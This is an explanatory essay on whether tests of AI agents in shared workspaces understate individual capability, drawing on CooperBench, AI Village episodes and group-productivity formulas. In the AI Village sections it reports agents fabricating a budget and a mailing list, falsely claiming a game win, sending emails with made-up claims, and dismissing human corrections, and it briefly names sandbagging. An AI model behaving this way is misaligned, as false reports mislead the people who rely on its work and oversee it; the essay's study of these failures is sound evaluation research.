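# Do shared-workspace tests understate what individual AI agents can do?

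## What a test in a shared workspace measures

A shared workspace is an environment in which several AI agents act at once on common files, machines, accounts or message channels. Some evaluators put agents in such an environment, give them one goal or several, and judge them by what happens there. One reason is that agents increasingly meet other agents in code repositories and booking systems, and testing an agent alone does not show how it copes with them. But agents that work side by side can also get in each other's way, so a poor result may come from this interference rather than the agent's own limits. In that case, anyone who treats the result as a measure of the agent's ability will underestimate it.

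### Models, scaffolds and agents

An agent is a language model running in a loop that lets it take many steps towards a goal. The model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model by itself answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. The scaffold is the software around the model that runs the loop. It supplies instructions, offers tools such as a command line or a web browser, carries out the tool calls that the model requests and feeds back the results. Some engineers call the part that runs the loop a "harness" and keep "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions. Others use either word for the whole layer, and the difference hardly matters for shared workspaces.

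At each step, a model can take into account only what is in its context window, the text it processes before producing its next output. The window holds the instructions, the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls and anything the scaffold has fetched from stored memory. Two agents have separate windows, even if they run on the same model. Something one agent has read is missing from the second agent's window unless the second agent receives it in a message or opens a file that contains it.

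An evaluation gives an agent a task and grades the result by some rule. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of an attempt, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. A booking agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has reserved a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. According to the guide, a test of an agent always tests the model and the scaffold together. The same model can do well with one scaffold and badly with another.

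Evaluators put work into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and embedding the model in a scaffold as elicitation techniques. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. An evaluator who skips this work risks reporting a figure that is too low. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would get the model to solve more tasks.

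### What the agents have in common

Shared workspaces vary a lot in how much the agents share. In the most limited ones, agents share little more than a message channel. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a coding benchmark, gives each of two agents its own container, a sealed-off copy of the program with everything needed to run it. The agents can message each other while they work, but their code changes are combined only at the end.

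Other set-ups add a shared place to work. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all of them used one forum and one code repository to build a game together. The agents in the AI Village, a public experiment with open-ended goals, each have a computer and share a group chat. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, a team of agents shares even its project files, along with a task list and a mailbox. Each agent still has its own context window, and the lead agent's conversation history does not carry over to its teammates, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. Separate Claude Code sessions can each work in a "worktree", a private working copy of the repository, but teammates are not isolated in this way, so Anthropic advises users to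 give each one a different set of files.

Agents can also share a scarce resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had agents draw on one budget of tokens (the units of text by which providers meter a model's use), one clinic calendar or one group food order. Each agent acted for a different person, and the group had no built-in common goal. Goals can even contradict each other outright. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents had to rewrite the same program on the same machine, each in a different programming language. A poor group result means something different in that case than it does for two agents on one team, so readers need to know which kind of workspace produced it.

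### Three quantities

*Individual capability* is what one agent can do alone with suitable tools, time and instructions. It therefore depends on how it is elicited, and is not really a single number. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an agent's ability as a function *s*(*x*), the score it reaches using an amount *x* of money, tokens or time. *More compute, more capability*, from AISI, argues that if the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. One of the institute's simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test with a lower limit would have made them all look incapable of it. A solo test can therefore also understate what an agent can do, and any reduction caused by a shared workspace adds to that.

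*Visible performance* is what observers see one agent achieve while other agents are present. Evaluators infer it from transcripts, messages, the history of changes to the code, or the number of finished tasks.

The *team result* is the score of the agents' joint output. It usually comes from the outcome, and it belongs to nobody in particular.

An agent can finish a shared-workspace test with no completed work without having failed at anything. In a Claude Code team, agents can claim items from the task list themselves. If a fast agent claims every item before its teammate gets to one, the team's result may be excellent, but the test gives no evidence of what the teammate could have done with the same list to itself.

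A shared-workspace test *hides* capability when someone infers an agent's individual capability from its visible performance or the team result, and the estimate is too low. Nothing is hidden from someone who only wants to know how well a given team delivers working software, since they can take the team result at face value. Hiding in this sense doesn't require intent by the agent. Deliberate underperformance in a test is a separate problem, which researchers call sandbagging.

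### Two features that work apart and fail together

Suppose a small program has a function called *export*, which writes a table of data to a text file. Agent A must make *export* compress the file. Agent B must add a *preview*, which calls *export* and then displays the first five lines of the file. Each agent works on its own copy of the program and has a description of only its own feature.

Agent A rewrites *export* to compress its output, then tests it by exporting a table, decompressing the file and comparing it with the original. In agent B's copy, *export* still writes plain text, so *preview* can open the file and display five lines. Both tests pass, and both agents stop with their features finished.

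Then the evaluator merges the two sets of changes. Agent A edited *export* and agent B added a new function further down, so they changed different lines and the merge produces no errors. In the merged program, however, *preview* opens a compressed file as if it were plain text and displays gibberish, so agent B's test now fails. The task counts as solved only if both features work, so the team scores zero.

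CooperBench's grading follows this pattern. If the two agents' changes conflict on the same lines, and a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts cannot reconcile them, both agents fail before any test runs. Otherwise, the evaluators run both features' tests on the merged program. They also check in advance that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution that passes every test. In the example, the joint solution adds one line to *preview* that decompresses the file first.

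Both agents completed their parts, but the team scored zero. Agent B's apparent performance depends on whether the evaluator checks its transcript, which contains a passing test, or the final program, which contains a broken feature. An evaluator who gives each agent a zero understates what each can do.

The more often agents' changes clash, the more the team's score understates what each agent can do alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two agents working alone completes its own feature 90% of the time, and that their failures are independent. Both features are then ready in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of tasks. This is below 90% even without clashes, because the test requires both agents to succeed. If half of those completed pairs clash on merging, the team scores about 40%, which is about 50 percentage points below each agent's success rate on its own feature.

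Agent B should have asked what else was changing, as a good engineer would have, and a test of teamwork should count the omission against both agents. But asking a colleague the right question is a different ability from writing a *preview* function, and an agent that works alone has no colleague to ask. Evaluators can separate the two abilities by also running a solo baseline, in which one agent does the whole task. That agent would have its own change to *export* in its context window when it wrote *preview*, though it could still fail because it has twice the work to do. The coordination loss is the amount by which the team result falls below the solo baseline, and researchers use several formulas to calculate it.

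### How a partner can flatter an agent

The same two features can produce the opposite error. CooperBench lets agents divide the work differently, as long as the merged program passes both sets of tests. Suppose agent A writes both the compression and the preview, while agent B only sends a message. The team still gets full marks, and crediting both agents with the success greatly overstates agent B's ability.

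A team's score can depend little on which agents work alongside the lead agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes teams in which a lead works with specialist peers and the final document is graded against a rubric. Swapping the lead changed the scores significantly, but swapping the peers under the same lead produced about as many wins as losses. A good score for such a team is therefore weak evidence that any particular peer is good.

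Copying has a similar effect and is harder to spot. An agent that is stuck can open the shared repository, find its partner's solution, and adapt it. Its visible performance then partly reflects its partner's skill. The resulting score is too high as an estimate of what the agent would do alone, but may be about right for an agent that will always work with such partners.

When all the agents run on one model, a group score can overstate what a single agent can do and still be a fair measure of what someone could get out of the model. AISI counts multi-agent set-ups among its elicitation techniques because several instances of a model can critique each other's answers and reach better conclusions. No single agent working alone would show that gain.

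Both errors can occur in the same team. A strong agent may make up for a weak one's shortcomings but also lose time to the weak one's mistakes. The team's score then falls between what the two would have scored alone, so it understates the strong agent's ability and overstates the weak one's.

### Three suspected causes

Interference and redundant work are two common causes of a team doing worse than its members could. Interference happens when one agent's actions damage or block another's work, as when the change to *export* broke *preview* in the example. Overwriting is a cruder form of interference, and Anthropic tells users of Claude Code teams to expect it when two teammates edit the same file. Work is redundant when two agents do the same job and only one copy is useful. *Coordination Matters* (2026), which deals with agents that learn by trial and error, groups interference and redundancy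 together as overlapping, conflicting or obstructive behaviour.

When judging an individual agent, it helps to distinguish overwritten work from duplicated work because they leave different evidence. An overwritten feature is gone from the final program, but the transcript still shows that the agent wrote it, so an evaluator who reads transcripts can give the agent credit. Duplicated work breaks nothing, but it uses up tokens. An agent that uses half its tokens on a job its partner has already done has only the other half for everything else, and its record resembles that of an agent with a smaller token budget.

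The remaining possible cause is miscommunication, meaning messages that are false, late, vague or never sent. Suppose agent A had told agent B that exported files would now be encrypted, when it was actually compressing them. Agent B might then have spent its whole session writing a competent but useless decryption routine. Reading the transcript helps less in this case, because it shows a capable agent working on the wrong task and contains no attempt at the right one that would help an evaluator judge whether agent B could do it.

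## The AI Village as a field record

Agents in the AI Village have shared a group chat every weekday since 1 April 2025, and they have interfered with one another, duplicated work and miscommunicated. Sage, a nonprofit, runs the Village and reports on it through AI Digest. The reports describe many episodes in detail, but Sage did not design the Village to measure what any one agent can do.

### How the Village works

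Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes 16 goals that Sage set for a changing group of agents from April to December 2025. In all, the agents ran on 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The goals included raising money for charity, selling merchandise and reducing global poverty, and each took 20 to 80 hours of running time.

Each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, a Google Workspace account and a GitHub account for storing code. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the model sees its instructions, its own notes, the latest events and a screenshot at each step, and picks one action, such as typing text or clicking at specific coordinates. Every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down whatever it wants to remember, and the agent then starts a new session with the updated notes. When the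 notes get too long, the agent has to shorten them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next.

The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. By late August 2026 it had 27, each on a different model, and a side Village open to humans had another 11, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*. Kozobarich, an outside observer who follows the project and compares it to a field site, writes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents now run for eight hours a day.

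In the first months, anyone watching could post in the group chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. Sage closed the main chat to the public in the summer of 2025, and by June 2026 its staff typically sent one message to start a goal and one to four more during the week. The agents therefore had a good deal of human help with some of the early results.

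The goals also differ in whether the result belongs to the team or to each agent. Organising an event is a joint task. When Sage asks each agent to build its own website, or to compete for the most sales, each agent has its own result, although the others can still help or distract it.

### An invented contact list

In May 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The main job of the agent running on OpenAI's o3 was to find a venue. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 worked from a budget that did not exist and sent one email to a venue in 26 days. It then announced an invented mailing list of 93 people and told the agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet 3.7 thought it was being told to make the file and created an empty one. All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the contents, even though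 several people told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the Village's help desk.

Tekofsky estimates that the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time. The AI Digest timeline lists 48 hours for the whole goal, so the search took about a sixth of the available time. The event took place in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came. If attendance had risen in proportion to working time, another eight hours would have brought in about five more guests, so the search explains only a small part of the gap between 23 and 100. The agents also lost time to the imaginary budget. Sonnet 3.7 negotiated with a venue by email before finding out that it charged $7,500. AI Digest suspects that the venue hunt would have gone much better with one of the Claude agents in charge.

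In its transcript for those four days, Opus 4 hunts for a file that did not exist, so a reader would learn little about how well it could promote an event. But the other agents showed a weakness of their own by believing o3. They wrote its claims into their notes without checking them, then disregarded the people who corrected them. One episode cannot show how often agents accept a false claim, but researchers have measured this in controlled tests. Working alone would not have protected an agent from its own false claims either. Later in 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most containing made-up claims about charity partnerships or a game's success.

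### Computers that seemed broken

In a contest to run the most profitable merchandise store, the agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept misclicking. It recorded the failures in its notes as software faults and came to treat each new misclick as another fault. According to Tekofsky, its reports then led other agents to doubt their own computers.

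Kozobarich and Horwitz write in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that the Claude agents stopped attempting some tasks. In their view, these agents were technically able to do the work, but their peers had convinced them that the environment was broken. Kozobarich and Horwitz also describe a week-long session, led by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the agents documented 26 supposed bugs.

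If Kozobarich and Horwitz are right, this hides capability more thoroughly than the search for the list did. An agent that never attempts a task leaves nothing to grade, so its record looks the same as if it couldn't do the task. The evidence is weak, though. Kozobarich and Horwitz are enthusiasts with no affiliation to Sage who have watched the Village for many hours, and they call their own article far from rigorous. They give no comparison with Claude agents that had never shared a chat with a Gemini agent.

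According to the timeline, during a debate contest in September 2025 the agents abandoned their debates to document bugs, and 48% of the bugs they had reported could not be reproduced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors. Even if the figure is right, about half of the reports may have described real faults, so some of the agents' caution may have been reasonable.

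### Copying in the games contest

In August 2025 Sage asked seven agents to complete as many computer games as they could in a week, running for three hours a day. They won none, by Binksmith's count in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, but some made progress. Opus 4 found 2048, a puzzle game in which the player slides numbered tiles with four keys and can get fairly far even with random moves. Sonnet 3.7 tried chess, solitaire, sudoku and Minesweeper without success, then followed Opus 4 to 2048 and slightly beat its best score.

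Tekofsky concludes that agents that copied a choice of game in this way scored higher than they would have alone. Sage reran the contest without letting the agents share information in the chat, and each agent stuck with the first game it chose. This rerun is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the Village's published record, because it kept the same goal and changed one condition. It supports the idea that the chat spread good choices, but Tekofsky gives no scores for the rerun, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

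Sonnet 3.7 copied the choice of game but had to make its own moves, so its score is decent evidence of how well it plays 2048. The score overstates only its ability to find a game that suits it. Copying could also fail to help. Grok 4, a model from xAI, briefly followed GPT-5 to Minesweeper, where GPT-5 had been playing about as well as chance.

Partners can do an agent's work as well as suggest good choices. When Sage asked each agent to build a personal website, Sonnet 3.7 had to build and deploy Grok 4's, according to the timeline. DeepSeek-V3.2, which cannot process images and so works only from a command line, sometimes asks other agents to do tasks that require seeing the screen. Crediting Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with everything finished in their names would overstate what they can do.

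The games contest also shows that the agents' own reports can be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.1 announced that it had won a game of Mahjong Solitaire, but Binksmith found that it had not matched a single pair of tiles. The timeline's machine-written summary still lists Opus 4.1 as the likely winner of the contest because it "finished" that game. An evaluator who used the summary to measure visible performance would have ranked the agents wrongly, and the timeline's other claims about individual agents may also be wrong.

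### When one agent works alone

In her list of the Village's limitations, Tekofsky writes that the best agents may be more capable alone because weaker agents sometimes derail them. She adds that Sage has run a few experiments giving a single agent one of the Village's goals, and that the agent was typically "similarly effective to the whole village".

This would be the most useful result in the record if Sage had published the details. Tekofsky does not name the models or goals, or give the number of runs, their running times or their scores. As of late November 2026, the list of posts on AI Digest's front page includes no title about the solo runs. MATS's *AI Village*, a call for researchers to work on the project under Tekofsky's supervision, suggests designing an experiment in which several models do better together than alone. Sage has released over a year of the Village's transcripts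 to researchers, but transcripts of shared runs cannot by themselves show what the same agents would have done alone.

If the report is accurate, the group's total output is a good estimate of what one agent can do alone, and the average output per agent is an underestimate. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten agents working together produce 20 pages of a website in a week, and one of them working alone also produces about 20. The average of two pages per agent then understates what that agent can do by a factor of about ten.

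That reasoning depends on how long the solo agent ran. If it ran for ten weeks, it used as many hours of agent time as the whole group. A matching total would then mean that the group lost no output by working together and finished sooner, and two pages a week would be a fair measure of each member. The phrase "similarly effective" fits both cases. The first reading seems more natural for a goal that Sage sets for a fixed number of days, but that is a guess.

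If Sage used its strongest model for the solo runs, the group's total approximates what the strongest member can do and may exceed what the weakest could. Members also contribute unequally. Sonnet 3.7 raised most of the roughly $2,000 that the Village collected for charity in 2025, so its share was close to the total. The other agents' shares are weak evidence of what they could do alone, because without Sonnet 3.7 they might have raised a similar amount or almost nothing.

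A solo agent can also match a group when the same obstacle stops both. In one goal, the agents designed an experiment on human subjects but recruited only 39 of the 126 participants they needed. According to the timeline, the causes were platform errors and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. If no agent can pass a CAPTCHA, the group's total is a fair estimate of what one agent would achieve in the Village, but it understates what either could do with a way past the CAPTCHA.

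Comparisons between two agents on the same goal are somewhat firmer. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches in a chess tournament, while Sonnet 3.7 completed 8. Opus 4.5 later made 18 exhibits for a digital museum, compared with Sonnet 3.7's 8. Both worked alongside mostly the same agents, so it is hard to attribute gaps that large to the others. Even so, Tekofsky cautions that the findings on relative performance reflect the shared setting.

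Sage has taken some steps against interference. It removed o3 after months of false claims. By June 2026 it usually split the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and the best open-source model, and one for all the others. Binksmith says this lets observers see how the newest models interact without distraction from less capable ones. The strong agents still share a room, so this does not test them individually. But according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, agents have damaged code repositories or interfered with each other's code in every goal so far.

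### Other reasons for weak results

The Village's reliance on graphical interfaces would hold its agents back to some extent even if each worked alone. Much of the time, agents have to work from screenshots and move a mouse, which was a particular weakness of models from early 2025. GPT-5 spent a day and a half of the five-day games contest writing a spreadsheet and trying to share it. Its reasoning also suggested that it could not see the Minesweeper board accurately. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which compares long-running tests of this kind, lists trouble with graphical interfaces among the Village's main limits and notes that it impeded basic tasks. Tekofsky expects agents that struggle with a mouse to do better on tasks they can complete through text or direct connections to software.

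The Village's general-purpose scaffold may also limit its agents. Sage tested this by adding a second Opus 4.5 agent with a scaffold based on Claude Code, and noticed no major difference between the two over four months. Binksmith infers that the Village's scaffold is unlikely to be much worse than the best general-purpose ones. He expects scaffolds built for a particular domain to do better, as they have for models playing Pokémon. The test covered only one model, and staff judged the results by impression. Both agents also worked in the Village, so the comparison can't show whether sharing a workspace with other agents limited them.

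Memory is harder to rule out because each model has one continuous instance in the Village, so observers cannot easily tell a trait of the model from an effect of what that instance has written down. The instance running on Gemini 2.5 Pro has been active for over 2,000 hours and has taken more than 358,000 actions on its computer, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would also have come to believe that the software was broken.

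An agent's notes alone seem able to derail its work for a week. During the games contest, o3 spent almost all its time looking for a spreadsheet that probably did not exist, because its notes still listed old tasks connected with the spreadsheet. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better for a while after Sage told it to assume that problems were its own mistakes. But as the agent repeatedly rewrote its notes, the instruction lost its meaning and the old habit returned.

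AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes a different remedy that Sage tried in 2026. By then Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes described an adversary working through its computer. Sage asked the other agents to help, and they talked Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the belief in nine minutes. The correction was still in its notes a week later. It accepted the Village's goals again but was no better at achieving them, because it kept misclicking and blaming bugs. This suggests that poor control of the computer limited the agent more than the belief in an adversary did. The test is imperfect, because one false belief had partly replaced another and the rest of the notes remained. But it does show other agents helping one that had got stuck on its own errors.

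These explanations overlap with interference. The false contact list did lasting damage partly because agents wrote it into their notes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's misclicks became a problem for others only when it announced them as bugs. A solo run by a fresh agent would remove both the other agents and the accumulated notes, so a better score would not show which of the two had lowered the original score.

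### The same goal a year later

The charity goal shows how much the outside world can affect a result. In 2025 the agents raised $1,984. Sage set the goal again in 2026 with much stronger models and aimed for a similar number of running hours, but the agents raised $510, about a quarter as much. Judged by donations alone, the newer models would seem far worse at fundraising.

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, rejects that conclusion. People following the project had been the main source of donations in 2025, but fewer were excited to follow it the second time, when they could no longer post in the chat to help the agents. A fundraiser run by AI agents was also less of a novelty. By her account, the agents' work had improved and included several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

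But the agents caused some of the shortfall themselves. They had spent the previous week talking to AI agents outside the Village, and they then directed most of their appeals to other AIs. On one small blogging platform for agents, the agent running on Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Kozobarich adds that the agents put more effort into proving that the fundraiser was trustworthy than into reaching human donors. However, they had less freedom to contact donors because Sage had already restricted unsolicited messages to people after earlier agents sent spam.

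The two totals therefore differ in audience, rules, human help and models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the models. A solo run of the same fundraiser months after the shared one would have the same problem, because potential donors would already have seen the first appeal. Sage would need to run both at the same time with separate but similar audiences, or choose a goal whose outcome does not depend on the public.

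## How the loss from working together is calculated

In the psychologist Ivan Steiner's 1972 formula, a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus its process loss. *The Ringelmann Effect* (Ingham, Levinger and colleagues, 1974) summarizes the terms. Potential productivity depends on what the task demands and what the members can do, and process loss is the shortfall from how they work together. An observer can measure only the actual productivity, so the size of the calculated loss depends on how the observer estimates the potential.

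### Pulling on a rope

Potential is easy to calculate when a group's output is the sum of what its members do. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how hard people pulled on a rope alone and in groups. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that one person averaged 63 kg, three people together 160 kg and eight people 248 kg. Three people have a potential of 3 × 63 = 189 kg, so they lost 29 kg, or 15%. Eight people have a potential of 8 × 63 = 504 kg, so they lost 256 kg, or just over half.

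For decades psychologists knew this result only from a short German summary, and Latane and colleagues took Ringelmann for a German psychologist who had never published the finding. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) described the original article.

The figures don't show whether the groups lost force because people pulled less hard when others were helping, or because they pulled just as hard but at slightly different moments. Ingham and colleagues separated these explanations with pretend groups. They first tested 17 real groups of students. Pairs reached 91% of their potential, groups of three 82% and groups of six 78%. They then blindfolded 36 other students, one at a time, and led each to believe that up to five people were pulling behind him. The supposed teammates swayed the rope and made sounds of effort but did not pull. Poor timing could not reduce the force because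 only one person was pulling, yet the students pulled at 85% of their solo strength when they believed they were in a group of three, and at 86% in a supposed group of six.

Real groups of six lost 22% of their potential. Subtracting the roughly 14 percentage points due to reduced effort leaves about 8 for poor coordination. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from experiments with different students and slightly different procedures. Latane and colleagues also point out that students watched when they were not pulling. A student pulling alone therefore had the largest audience and may have tried harder because of it.

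Their own experiment kept the audience constant and had people shout instead. Participants wore headphones playing loud noise so they couldn't hear who else was shouting. Real groups of six produced 36% of their potential sound, while people who wrongly believed five others were shouting with them produced 74% of their solo level. In this task, reduced effort explains 26 percentage points of the loss and coordination explains the other 38, so the split varies with the task.

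An evaluator could use the same design on AI agents by telling an agent it has teammates and then running it alone. If the agent scored lower than usual, the cause would be that it expected help, since no teammate would be there to overwrite its files or mislead it.

### Pooling the work of people who are apart

Adding up solo results works for rope pulling but not for most tasks. A more general method is to use a nominal group, in which several people work separately and the experimenter pools what they produce as if they had been a team. The pooled result serves as the potential output of a real group of the same size.

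In an invented example, four people working apart each list 10 ideas, and 28 different ideas remain after the experimenter removes duplicates. Four other people meet and list 20. The meeting produced twice as many ideas as one person working alone, but eight fewer than the four people working apart.

For questions with one right answer, the experimenter can pool answers by majority vote. If five people each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, at least three of them will be right 84% of the time. The group therefore scores 14 points higher than its average member without any discussion. If the same five people talk and reach 80%, they do better than any of them would alone, but 4 points worse than if they had voted without talking.

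### Formulas for AI agents

Researchers who study AI agents often compare a team with a solo baseline. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, split each problem into two parts, neither of which is enough to solve it. Two copies of a model receive one part each and exchange messages until they settle on an answer. In the solo baseline, one copy receives both parts and gets one chance to revise its answer. Every answer earns a score between 0 and 1, and the tax is the difference between the average scores:

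tax = solo score − team score

For example, if the solo agent scores 0.90 and the pair scores 0.60, the tax is 0.30. If the pair consists of two different models, the tax is the stronger model's solo score minus the pair's score.

Sun and colleagues also report the tax divided by the solo score. In the example, this is 0.30 ÷ 0.90, so the pair scores a third lower than one agent working alone.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, divide a set of data among *k* agents and ask them for an answer that depends on all of it. They define the relative coordination cost as

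1 − SR(*k*) / SR(1)

where SR(*k*) is the success rate of *k* agents and SR(1) is that of one agent with all the data. On the simplest type of task, one agent running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 96.7% of the time and two agents 82.0%. The cost is 1 − 82.0/96.7, or 15.2%. This formula looks different from the ratio form of the tax, but the two are algebraically the same.

The choice between the difference and the ratio matters more, because they can rank the same results differently. When Liu and colleagues divided the simplest tasks among 20 agents, the team scored 48.0%, while an agent working alone scored 63.3%. With 50 agents, the team scored 18.0% and the solo agent 33.3%. The difference is 15.3 points in both cases, but the ratio rises from 24.2% to 45.9%. The solo score fell because the total amount of data grows with the number of agents, so SR(1) is measured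 again for each team size. The ratio can also make a small gap look large when the solo score is very low. On the hardest tasks with 100 agents, the solo agent scored 10% and the team zero, which is a 100% loss by the ratio. Readers can avoid being misled if researchers publish both the solo and team scores.

These formulas also use a different potential from the one used for ropes. In the earlier example, ten agents working together write 20 pages in a week, the same as one agent working alone. The solo-minus-team formula gives a loss of zero because the group did no worse than one agent. If the work is additive, Steiner's rule gives a potential of 200 pages and a loss of 90%, which is the share of the ten agents' combined capacity that produced nothing.

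### What a team has to beat

A team usually also consumes far more model output than one agent. If it scores higher, the agents may have helped one another, or the extra output may have done the work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a way to separate these explanations. PACE stands for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation. It starts from an accounting identity:

team − single = (team − best without communication) + (best without communication − single)

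"Single" is the score of one agent that answers once. "Best without communication" is the highest score possible with the same models and tools, within the team's budget, if no line of work could use another's results. Voting among many separate answers and having one agent think for longer both count as working without communication. The first bracket is the coordination effect, and the second is the effect of the larger budget.

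The identity always holds because the middle term cancels out. It doesn't show what caused a gain, and nobody can observe the best possible score without communication. Researchers can only test baselines such as a vote among five answers, which may score below that best. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore sets a rule for what each comparison can prove. Researchers first declare which of six resources they will compare: thinking tokens (those a model spends on reasoning before it answers), total tokens, money, time, number of independent answers and use of outside tools.

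| Resources the baseline used | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No more than the team | Baseline matches or beats the team | Communication brought no gain |
| No more than the team | Team wins | Undetermined, since the extra resources may explain the win |
| At least as much as the team | Team wins | The team has a gain over this baseline |
| More than the team | Baseline wins | Undetermined, since the baseline's extra resources may explain its win |

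The rule makes gains expensive to prove. A debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds needs *K* × *T* model calls, and after the opening round each agent also has to read what the others wrote. By PACE's formula, such a debate uses as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. For five agents and three rounds, this comes to 15 + 40*r*. If the model writes a fifth of the tokens, the debate costs as much as 23 separate answers. In an experiment of this size, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured a cost of about 22. Anyone who wants to prove that the debate helped should therefore compare it with a vote among at least that many answers, not five.

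### A gain that turns into a loss

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave seven sets of questions to two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Five copies of a model each answered a question, then read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds. A majority vote decided the final answer. For comparison, Choi and colleagues also took a majority vote on the answers given before any debate, and measured how well a single copy did alone.

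Averaged over all 14 combinations of model and question set, a single run scored 0.670, the debate 0.715 and the vote among five first answers 0.747. The debate gained 0.045 over a single run, but the vote alone gained 0.076, so debating after the first answers lost 0.031 of the vote's gain. (These differences come from unrounded scores.) The vote also used fewer resources, because the five first answers are part of the debate. Under PACE's rule, debating therefore brought no gain on average.

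The loss varies a lot across the 14 combinations. The vote matched or beat the debate in eight of them. The debate did better in the other six, which the rule leaves undetermined because the debate used more model output. A single arithmetic test, on which Qwen's vote scored 0.99 and its debate 0.76, accounts for more than half of the average loss. Leaving it out reduces the average loss from 0.031 to 0.016. However, these figures come from a fairly favourable version of the debate. When the Qwen copies debated for five rounds, their average fell to 0.705, which is below the 0.721 of a single copy.

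### Nine studies with new baselines

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the same rule to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies. In 356, the team did no better than a baseline that had used no more resources. In 51, the team beat a baseline that had used at least as much, and the other 109 were undetermined. On average, the teams scored 0.032 below a single answer and 0.042 below stronger baselines, which were either votes among several answers or single agents with a matched budget.

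Five of the studies compared the team with both a single answer and a vote. The team beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it did not beat the vote. Most of those 53 leads over the single answer were small enough to be noise, and by one estimate only 15 were clear wins.

These averages do not estimate how often teams lose in general, because six of the nine studies are sceptical audits of multi-agent systems and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The average loss is smaller where researchers matched a resource such as thinking tokens (0.012) than where they used a vote without matching the budget (0.051). Only two studies matched a resource, so the difference could reflect their choice of tasks. The audit did not test agents that run tools or code in parallel, so its averages may not apply to a team that shares a code repository.

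### Equal thinking tokens

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) is one of the studies that matched a resource. Tran and Kiela allowed each system the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. A single agent could use all the tokens itself, while the members of a team had to divide them. They tested five kinds of team, including a debate and a sequential team, in which a planner breaks the question into steps and passes them along a chain of workers.

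With 1,000 thinking tokens, the lone agent averaged 0.418 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.388 for the debate and 0.379 for the sequential team. At 10,000 tokens, the lone agent's lead over the debate shrank to 0.006. Part of the loss at small budgets may therefore come from splitting the tokens, since two debaters who share 1,000 have only 500 each. An evaluator who judges the model by one debater's answer would underestimate it even if the partner did no harm, because that debater had half the allowance or less.

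The lone agent did not always use its whole allowance. On one set of questions with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer than 300 visible thinking tokens on average when it worked alone, and about 500 in the sequential team. This strengthens the result, because the lone agent still did better with fewer tokens, which rules out a gain from working together.

A theorem from information theory explains why the lone agent should have an advantage. If agents write their messages from a text, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the text does, so an ideal reader of the full text would do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, and Tran and Kiela found two exceptions. With only 100 tokens, the debate beat the lone agent by 0.370 to 0.290, although they say that so few tokens produce no useful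 reasoning in either system. The sequential team also won when Tran and Kiela masked 70% of the text or replaced it with random words, perhaps because working in steps helped filter out the noise.

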